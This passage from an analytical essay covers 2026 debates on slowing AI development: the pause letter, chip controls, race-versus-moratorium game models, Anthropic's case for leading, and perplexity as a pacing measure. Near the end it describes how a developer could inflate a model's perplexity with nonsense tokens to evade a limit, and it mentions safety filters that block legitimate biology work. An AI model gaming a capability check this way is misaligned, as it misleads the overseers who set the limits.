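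Maas doesn't conclude that restraint would be easy for AI. Countries and companies have more readily given up technologies that took a long time to develop, had uncertain rewards, and earned nothing along the way. Restraint was also easier when a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. AI developers, by contrast, are numerous and sell products at every stage of development. Public dislike may be the condition AI comes closest to meeting. In a poll cited by Roussel and colleagues, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

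### The 2023 pause letter

The most direct test of voluntary restraint came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published an open letter. In it, the Institute called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and about 60% of people in one poll supported the idea. But no leading developer paused, and OpenAI's first pause for safety came more than three years later. Some people who fear superintelligence, including Zvi, thought the letter was a mistake.

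Russell and Bengio testified to the Senate subcommittee that summer. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, dismissed a pause, saying "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush with few law enforcers. Blumenthal was well placed to propose the missing laws, but Leach argues that he was less willing to consider them because he believed AGI was inevitable.

The letter's failure is good evidence that a public appeal doesn't stop companies that are competing closely. No government tried to impose the pause, so the failure shows little about what governments can do.

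### Chips as a point of control

Governments that wanted to enforce a pause could start by restricting the supply of advanced chips, which developers need in huge numbers to train a frontier model. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of these chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands sells, so a few governments could limit everyone else's supply. Anthropic says that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power, partly because of American export controls.

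Governments may not use their control over the chip supply consistently. Former national security adviser Jake Sullivan called President Trump's December 2025 decision to allow H200 chip sales to China "nuts". Brookings was less alarmed and cited research showing that badly designed export controls have often backfired. A moratorium would be even harder for the countries that control the supply, because they would have to restrict their own developers as well as their rivals.

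Better software also weakens control over chips, since developers learn to get more out of each one. Epoch AI has estimated that, in past years, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew roughly fourfold each year, while better methods roughly tripled what developers could do with a given amount. Together, these rates amount to about a twelvefold gain each year.

If governments used chip controls to freeze the size of training runs, the gain would fall from twelvefold to threefold. Progress that would have taken 5 years would then take about 11 (5 × log 12 / log 3). Under these assumptions, chip controls would delay development by about 6 years but not stop it.

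The real figure could be higher or lower. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also need chips, so a strict limit on chips would slow software progress too. But AI agents could speed up the search for better methods on the chips that developers already own. Chip controls therefore work best if governments introduce them before AI can do most of the research.

### When countries would prefer a moratorium

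Countries that could enforce a moratorium might still not want one. Grace uses a simple game to show how their preference depends on how dangerous AI is. Two players each own 10 units. Building AI costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. But if either builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything. One player's average gain or loss is as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
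|---|---|---|
| Player holds back | 0 | −10 |
| Player builds | −1 | −6 |

With these payoffs, each player should copy the other, as in a stag hunt, if the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%. Below 45%, a player should build regardless of what the rival does, and above 90% it should never build. Grace made up the payoffs, so the percentages are only illustrative.

In a May 2026 model, Roussel and colleagues ask the same question about two states competing to build superintelligence. A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its system, both states get −C. A winner that paused is always safe, but one that raced has a 15% chance of catastrophe. Racing makes a state more likely to win, especially when uncertainty about the technology (σ) is low.

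Take two equally capable states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one races alone, its chance rises to 82%, a gain of 32 points. But 15% of its wins would then be catastrophes, and each of these costs it the 1 it would have had plus C. It should therefore pause if

0.82 × 0.15 × (1 + C) ≥ 0.32 × W,

which means that C must be at least about 1.6. In other words, both states prefer a moratorium that the other observes if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good.

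A state whose rival is racing needs a stronger reason to pause, because its chance of winning falls to 18% if it pauses. The table gives both thresholds for equally capable states, using the three combinations of W and σ that Roussel and colleagues use as examples.

| W | σ | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
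| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Both states race below the lower threshold and pause above the higher one, where neither needs to trust the other. Between the two thresholds they face a stag hunt, in which a moratorium holds only if each expects the other to keep to it. A smaller prize and more uncertainty both make pausing easier.

When one state is clearly ahead, the state behind is harder to persuade to pause. With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a lead that gives the leader an 88% chance of winning on equal terms, the leader will pause whatever its rival does once C reaches about 1.4, but the weaker state will join it only once C reaches about 3.6.

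Almost anyone who thought superintelligence might kill everyone would put C well above 1.6, so the more important disagreement is over the 15% risk. If a state thought the risk was 5%, and racing gave it the same extra speed, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to 6.8. Roussel and colleagues based the 15% estimate on surveys of AI researchers, but governments may not believe them.

Both governments also have to be convinced. Suppose one thinks C is 5 and the other thinks it is 1. The second will race whatever happens. The first would have joined a moratorium, but 5 is too low to make it pause alone, so it races as well. Roussel and colleagues assume that both governments know the value of C, and leave differences in belief to later work.

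The paper argues that concern is rising, and cites the pause letter, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023 and President Biden's executive order of that year. But Trump revoked the order in 2025, so official concern can fall too. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter and called in October 2025 for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that developers can build it safely.

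The model may also make pausing look better than it would be in reality. In it, a state that pauses can still win, and its superintelligence is then certain to be safe. A real pause might end with the safety problems unsolved, or last so long that nobody gets the benefits. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that self-interest may not be enough, because states would need ways to verify that the other side had stopped.

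### Whether predicting AGI helps to bring it about

Critics accuse people who call AGI inevitable of helping to make it so. Fisher and Severini write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. This belief encourages a race and can also discourage legislators from acting, as it seems to have discouraged Blumenthal.

Executives can spread the belief that AGI is inevitable through the way they write about AI. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines a 2024 essay in which Sam Altman describes how humanity, after thousands of years of discovery, learned to "melt sand", turn it into computer chips and end up with AI. This account makes AI seem to follow naturally from earlier inventions and leaves out the decisions of companies such as his own. The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, quoted in Technology and Society's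 *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), argue that when influential people believe technology drives history, their belief has real consequences even if it is false.

In January, Amodei called the belief that AI will inevitably bring doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". If such pessimism can discourage people from making AI safe, pessimism about slowing AI development can likewise discourage them from trying.

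Leach also finds a contradiction in the Senate hearings, where industry representatives described AI as unstoppable but warned that strict rules would hold it back. The representatives could reply that American rules would stall American companies while foreign ones continued. This would resolve the contradiction, but they would be conceding that a government can slow the developers under its authority.

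The main defence of continuing to develop AGI is that one company's withdrawal would change little. This is probably true of when AGI arrives, since several rivals are only weeks or months behind. But every company can make the same argument. If eight developers all act on it, all eight continue, even though withdrawing together would make a great difference.

Grace's game shows how much the case for building depends on whether one more developer adds to the danger. In the game, the chance of disaster is the same whether one player builds or both do. A player who is sure that the other will build should therefore build too unless disaster is more than 90% likely, and making the disaster ten times as bad doesn't change that figure. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a state that pauses may still win and build a safe system, so even pausing alone reduces the danger somewhat.

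The defence also covers only what a company builds, not what its executives say. An executive who tells legislators that nobody can stop AI may affect every developer those legislators could regulate. The executive could instead say that the company will continue for now but would stop under a verified agreement. The company would build the same models in the meantime, but legislators and rivals would have a reason to find out whether such an agreement is possible.

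## The case for safety-minded developers taking the lead

A company that fears AI may decide that it can do more good by building the technology than by staying out. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with versions of this argument, which has four premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not a careful company takes part.
2. Developers differ in how much care they take.
3. A company at the frontier can influence how its rivals build AI and how governments regulate it.
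4. That influence reduces the danger by more than the company adds to it by speeding up development.

If all four premises are true, a careful company should build frontier models, and preferably the best ones. The first premise is fairly safe to accept for a single company with close rivals, but much less safe for governments acting together.

The second also has decent support. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine developers on their precautions. The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns* reported that Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Institute had no wish to flatter Anthropic, since its chair, Max Tegmark, signed a statement four months later calling the company unsafe. But xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba didn't answer the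 Institute's survey, so they may do more than the graders could see. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported Mistral's complaint that the method penalises open models, whose users add their own controls.

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish, because it requires comparing the actual world with one in which the company never existed. Amodei accepts that this is the right comparison. He says Anthropic's founders hoped to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without them.

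### From OpenAI to Anthropic

In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that probably nothing would stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. The email became public years later through a lawsuit between the two men. They and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit that December. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI added a third premise, claiming that it had to be at the cutting edge to have enough influence.

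Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and became one of the main figures behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and seven former employees founded Anthropic the next year. Several former employees told Nolan for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology.

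They had personal reasons too. Mint's *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI* describes a struggle over power and credit. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, Amodei repeatedly felt sidelined. One early dispute between Amodei and Greg Brockman was over whether OpenAI might someday sell AGI to governments, or to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, an idea Amodei found completely unacceptable.

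Altman wanted an alternative to Google, and Amodei's group wanted an alternative to OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever's start-up, Safe Superintelligence, was a later offshoot of OpenAI. People who believe that some developers are more careful than others are likely to think the current leader isn't careful enough, and those with enough money and talent can start another company. By November 2026, the two companies with the strongest public models had both been founded partly because of the argument that safety-minded developers should take the lead.

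### Research and defence

A frontier developer can study the most capable models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say their researchers learn more from these than from weaker ones. It can also see how people try to misuse them. Amodei says that Anthropic has blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons, and that its own trials of how much the models help with such work produced concerning results. A safety institute with no customers would find it hard to learn about attempted misuse for itself.

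The same models can help with defence. Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. When Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, they could look for flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable model.

Being first matters a lot for defence but much less for research. A company whose best model is two months behind its rival's can still study a very capable system. Outside researchers could too if developers gave them access. So the research argument supports staying close to the frontier but doesn't by itself justify trying to lead.

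### Influence on law

Legislators listen to companies that build the technology, so a careful company can ask them for stricter rules. In a reply to a critic, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. He says the company wanted a stronger law than the one that passed, at a time when supporting regulation was politically dangerous. In June 2026, he called for the government to have the power to block model releases.

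The same access lets a company weaken rules or tailor them to itself. In September 2026, somebody leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model with insufficient safeguards, but it would also override some state laws. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because states would lose so much.

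Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that Congress should override state laws only in return for a very strong national standard. He promised to clarify in the draft which powers states would keep. Mowshowitz answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft was nowhere near that standard. Two months later, Amodei wrote that any federal law should mainly set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. If the criticism helped to change his mind, outsiders had at least as much influence on Anthropic as the company had on the law.

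Influence over what people discuss is harder to measure. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present dangers, such as the military use of AI. In the same report, the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson pointed out that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Leading the field had not persuaded President Trump, the most powerful person either company needed to convince, who dismissed the talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax".

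### How much time a lead gives

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can use its lead to work on safeguards. It can delay releasing a finished model to make it safer and still release it no later than its rivals release theirs.

Anthropic did something like this in 2026. Amodei says it had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make one generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He thinks the delay used up a significant part of the company's lead of several months. The public scores fit his account. Claude Fable 5's lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index in June was worth only about three weeks of progress, so Anthropic apparently gave up most of its measurable lead for about four months of preparation.

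Its lead in November looked larger at first. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on November 9 and scored 174, against 169 for the previous record-holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier trend of 14 points a year, the lead was worth

5/14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months.

On November 17, eight days after Anthropic released its newest model, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's next model had roughly tied it. The calculation had compared Anthropic's model with one that OpenAI released in September, and OpenAI had since trained a better one. A company that trusted the figure might have planned four months of safety work and lost its lead in the second week.

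The index also leaves out unreleased models. Anthropic had Mythos-class models for about four months before the public could use one, so the error in a company's public ranking can be as large as the November lead.

Models that anyone can download set another limit. A developer can't recall such a model after releasing it, and users can remove its safeguards. In July, China's Kimi K3 came within three points of Anthropic's Fable on Artificial Analysis' index, though Mowshowitz, in *AI #177 Part 2*, suspected that Kimi's score overstated its abilities. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from the same index that Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on December 3. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability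 at six to seven months. A leader that withholds a model with dangerous hacking skills might therefore give defenders about half a year before anyone can download something similar.

Whether that time is worth having depends on how much the leader has sped up everybody else. Suppose that a careful company's presence makes its rivals reach a dangerous level of capability *a* months sooner, and that the company gets there *L* months before them. Researchers everywhere lose *a* months of ordinary safety work. The careful company gains *L* months with the dangerous model itself, each worth *r* months of ordinary work. Considering time alone, its presence helps if

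rL > a.

If a month with the model is worth three ordinary months, a lead of 4.3 months makes up for speeding up the field by up to 13 months, but a lead of eight days makes up for only 24 days. Anthropic has been building models since 2021, and it would be surprising if it had sped up its rivals by less than 24 days. The time argument therefore works only if the lead is much longer than the one outsiders could see in late November. Otherwise, the case for taking the lead has to rest mainly on another benefit.

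### The race to the top

Amodei relies mostly on the race-to-the-top argument. In his November 2026 essay, he argues that other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and that its detailed risk reports help the public oversee the industry. Responsible practices also attract talented people, which gives competitors a reason to match them.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. When they accept, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference. He says that once a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He compares these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate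 them because nobody directs them.

Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Cult of Safety* partly supports him. It reports that when Meta tried to hire Anthropic's researchers in 2025, Meta's leaders assured them that the company would move away from open-source models, which many at Anthropic considered dangerous. So a rival at least adjusted its promises to suit safety-minded recruits. But in August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg was still arguing for lighter regulation of open-weight models.

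Zvi Mowshowitz likes the recruitment effect but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate their praise for its practices. A company that loses such a candidate may then overestimate how much recruits care about those practices. Still, if the practice is good, the exaggeration does little harm.

Amodei denies that this means rushing, but he acknowledges "a real tension", because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards while also speeding up the field. In a footnote, he adds that a company that is behind can still drive a race to the top, though less powerfully.

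Anthropic has not always been so measured. After the White House announced an accord on superintelligence that autumn, the company said that "you can't do safety from second place". The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the remark in a list of complaints about Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled this better.

### What rivals copied and what companies dropped

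A recent example of copying involves embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them in September 2026 without waiting for anyone else. Altman soon announced that OpenAI would also let independent evaluators in, according to Alberto, and the White House accord encouraged similar steps across the industry.

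Rivals have been slower to copy practices that drive customers away. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and Amodei says some competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. He also says that, as far as he knows, no other frontier company has followed Anthropic in refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *‘We cannot in good conscience accede to their request’*, he wrote that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off users linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

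That statement was part of a dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026. Anthropic refused to give the military full access to Claude because it feared that the government would use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk". Altman then announced that OpenAI would do classified work for the department, while the government barred Anthropic from doing business with the Pentagon. Anthropic's refusal cost it revenue but did not keep the Pentagon from finding another supplier.

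Companies also followed one another in lowering their standards. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

| Anthropic's practice | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Safety framework, 2023 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within eight months |
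| Filters against biological weapons | Some companies copied them, and some advertised fewer restrictions |
| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators |
| No sales to Chinese-controlled companies | No frontier company had followed, according to Amodei |
| Limits on military use, 2026 | OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon |
| Promise to pause, 2023 | Anthropic withdrew it in 2026 |

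These cases suggest that the race to the top works best for practices that require little sacrifice or that recruits and customers like. Even the successes are hard to credit to Anthropic alone. Governments were asking for safety frameworks around the time OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had its own reasons to welcome outside evaluators.

### One more competitor

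Each careful company that joins the race adds a competitor, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, more teams usually increase the danger. Defenders of joining reply that one more developer makes little difference when several are already close. The November scores seem to support them, because if Anthropic had not released Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra would have brought the record to about the same level eight days later.

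But that comparison assumes OpenAI would have worked just as fast without Anthropic. Altman declared a "code red" when Google overtook OpenAI in 2025, so he does respond to strong rivals. A fair estimate of Anthropic's effect on speed would need to include the extra effort and investment it has prompted elsewhere since 2021, which nobody has measured.

Distrust of rivals may also push a careful company to hurry. Jacob Coxon, who did research at OpenAI and Anthropic, said when he resigned in September that the two companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety, Fortune (2026) reported. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake for civilisation. He said Anthropic's staff had, but that the company was stuck in a race to be first because it believed nobody else would act responsibly, according to the Greek site Newsbeast's *Οι προειδοποιήσεις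 για την εκτός ελέγχου ΑΙ* (2026).

If Coxon is right, the second premise can undermine the fourth. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, a company that considers its rivals reckless has high enmity towards them, which makes it less careful. A company that cared only about profit might find it easier to accept second place.

### How success changes a company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and within five years had lost the trust of the people who founded Anthropic. Some critics think Anthropic is now changing in the same way. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that fundraising and competition drive the company's decisions more than its formal safety rules do.

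Anthropic had roughly 2,000 employees in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Opinion, and more than 5,000 by late November, according to Nolan. Most of its staff therefore joined within the past year. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

Anthropic now also has public shareholders. The Oxford researcher Fazl Barez finds it ironic that the company proposed slowing frontier AI development just before a share sale that could make slowing down harder, the Italian newspaper Alto Adige reported in *Ricercatori scettici sugli ambiziosi programmi scientifici di Anthropic*.

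Anthropic's structure gives it some protection from commercial pressure, because public shareholders have almost no control. But the company still needs money for chips, and many of its staff own shares. Most of the sacrifices Amodei lists came before the flotation. The main evidence since then is the delay he announced in training the company's next model. How the company behaves when a delay would badly hurt its share price will be a better test.

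### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories complain that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement "yet races to build it first". They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

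At least 80 prominent people had signed the petition when The National published *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Several leaders of groups that campaign for a pause signed, but so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People who want opposite things from AI can agree that a company is hypocritical without agreeing that it should have stayed out of the race. So the range of signatories is better evidence about Anthropic's reputation than about whether having a careful developer in the lead makes the world safer.

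Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, comes closest to attacking the argument for taking the lead. He said that the signatories all see the danger of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*). A company that believes losing the lead would hand the technology to someone worse can justify almost any step that keeps it ahead.

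The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the statement, makes more specific charges. One is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as an advantage. Anthropic's share filing does describe a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude can help build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. Amodei has also proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The two positions are compatible if the limit still lets AI do much of the work, but Anthropic profits from getting as close to the limit as it can.

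The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is largely accurate, since it withdrew its promise to pause. The signatories' claim that it did so "quietly" is less fair, because the company published the new policy and explained the change. The Center alleges that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills in California and New York, while Amodei says that it pushed for a stronger SB 53. Both could be true if they refer to different bills or to different stages of the same bill.

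Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had tried to show a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center". Amodei had answered similar criticism in more detail in his reply to Calvin. He admitted some mistakes but argued that Anthropic's costly choices for safety, such as the delay of Mythos and the dispute with the Pentagon, far outweighed the complaints.

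Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive and doesn't think any of them was a scheme. But he thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to make them, in ways the public couldn't see. An expensive choice is weaker evidence of a company's values if the company had little alternative.

### Careful is not the same as safe

The most careful developer may still be far too careless. The Future of Life Institute's graders ranked Anthropic first overall but judged that all nine companies were failing to guard against existential threats. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that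 many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to cause such a disaster.

Someone could answer that a careful leader only has to be safer than whoever would otherwise lead, but whether that is enough depends on how much safer it is. Suppose that superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe if an ordinary developer builds it first and a 10% risk if a careful one does. If the careful company joins the race, it has a 50% chance of being first, but joining also speeds up the race, which adds *x* percentage points to the risk whoever wins. The total risk is then (15 + *x*)%, compared with 20% if the company stays out, so joining lowers the risk if *x* is less than 5.

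If the careful company's system would carry an 18% risk, joining helps only if *x* is less than 1. In a race to the top, where the company's example also brought its rivals' risk down to 18%, it could add up to 2 points through speed before joining did more harm than good. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the graders' failing marks matter. If even the best developer has no adequate protection against losing control of superintelligence, it may be only slightly safer than its rivals where the stakes are highest.

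Amodei thinks a developer's choices make a large difference, because the right ones in training, testing and inspecting models can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz calls this the theory that operational excellence and a moderate amount of caution are enough. He agrees that careful work solves most of the problems with today's systems, but considers Anthropic's idea of the "top" in a "race to the top" woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

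He also draws a practical conclusion from Amodei's footnote. If a company can raise its rivals' standards from second or joint first place, it doesn't have to be ahead to run a race to the top. It could stay close enough to attract good researchers and study strong models while letting others set new records. It would lose some influence and could no longer give defenders the first look at a dangerous model, but rivals would have one less competitor to chase.

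## How developers could slow down together

If one company gave up its lead, the others would still race one another. In the second half of 2026, executives and staff at the main developers therefore proposed that the companies slow down together.

Fleets that share a fishing ground have a similar problem, because each boat gains by catching more and all of them lose when the fish run out. For a catch limit to work, the fleets have to agree on a measure (tonnes landed), a threshold (the quota), a condition for exceeding it (a survey that finds more fish), a means of verification (inspectors at the harbour) and a penalty for breaking the limit (a lost licence). Without inspectors, a quota mostly benefits captains who lie about their catch. An agreement to slow AI needs the same five parts, and most of the 2026 proposals lack several of them.

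### The proposals of 2026

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so their statement has none of the five parts.

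The signatories were probably more important than the request. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps create common knowledge that developers may need to coordinate. That is useful in a stag hunt, where each developer holds back only if it trusts the others to do the same. Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence warned that pacing AI development works only if countries do it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

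In September, Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, so that a means of verification would exist before there were any limits to verify. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could check that the other was complying.

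OpenAI proposed "evolving limits" in November. Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds, and nobody would pass one without demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and as people became more capable.

On November 30, Amodei outlined a law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit is the most concrete. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post about the essay, Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.

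The table compares these proposals with the White House accord that six companies signed in September. A dash means the proposal omits that part.

| Proposal | Measure | Threshold | Condition for passing | Verification | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees, July | – | – | – | – | – |
| Amodei, September | Rate of progress | Not set | Common safety standards | Embedded evaluators | Government support, not specified |
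| White House accord, September | – | – | – | External auditors, for safety controls | – |
| OpenAI, November | Perplexity and other tests | A series, the first not set | Better monitoring, not specified | – | – |
| Amodei, November | Completion of a new frontier model | Its use in building a successor | A wait of 60 to 90 days | Auditors and embedded evaluators | Legal duty |

### How perplexity works

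Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. The score depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next.

Suppose a passage has three tokens and a model gives the right ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model's uncertainty was, on average, that of a choice between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each right token a probability of 1/2 would have a lower perplexity, 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call log-perplexity or pretraining loss. With natural logarithms, the two models score 1.39 and 0.69.

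In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared measure and published the company's scores. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. The third column below assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What the model could newly do |
|---|---|---|---|
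| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Reason usefully step by step |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Solve open problems in mathematics |
| Next range | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki chose perplexity mainly because it stays useful as models improve. The tests researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were too easy by the time of GPT-4, but any model can still get a little better at predicting text. He also thinks surprising new abilities mostly come from better prediction, so a limit on perplexity could guard against dangers nobody has thought to test for.

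Pachocki is also worried about timing. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when an upgraded model suddenly began solving one after another. He thinks the same could happen in research on pretraining as early as 2027. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but not quickly enough to keep up.

### Objections to perplexity

Pachocki himself listed four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Developers use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. Even a perfect model couldn't predict all of a text, so nobody knows the lowest possible score.

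The unknown minimum makes it hard to space out a series of limits. Suppose the minimum is 0.60. Improving from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of a model's avoidable error, and improving from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half of what remains. The second improvement may be just as important, though it looks half as large. Evenly spaced limits would therefore allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December by publishing the company's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that it ignores reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability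 scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

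OpenAI's curve shows that such a limit could have missed years of progress. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was barely better at prediction than GPT-4 almost three years earlier. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from training after pretraining and from reasoning models. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so perplexity would be a better guide now than it was in 2024.

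The second drawback Kaplan raises is that a developer could easily make its score worse without making its model weaker, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). For example, a developer could have its model spread 10% of its probability over nonsense tokens that never occur. Every correct token would get nine tenths of its former probability, and log-perplexity would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. A model with a true score of 0.69 would appear to score 0.80, and the developer could filter out the nonsense whenever it used the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make a similar point in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, using the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z.

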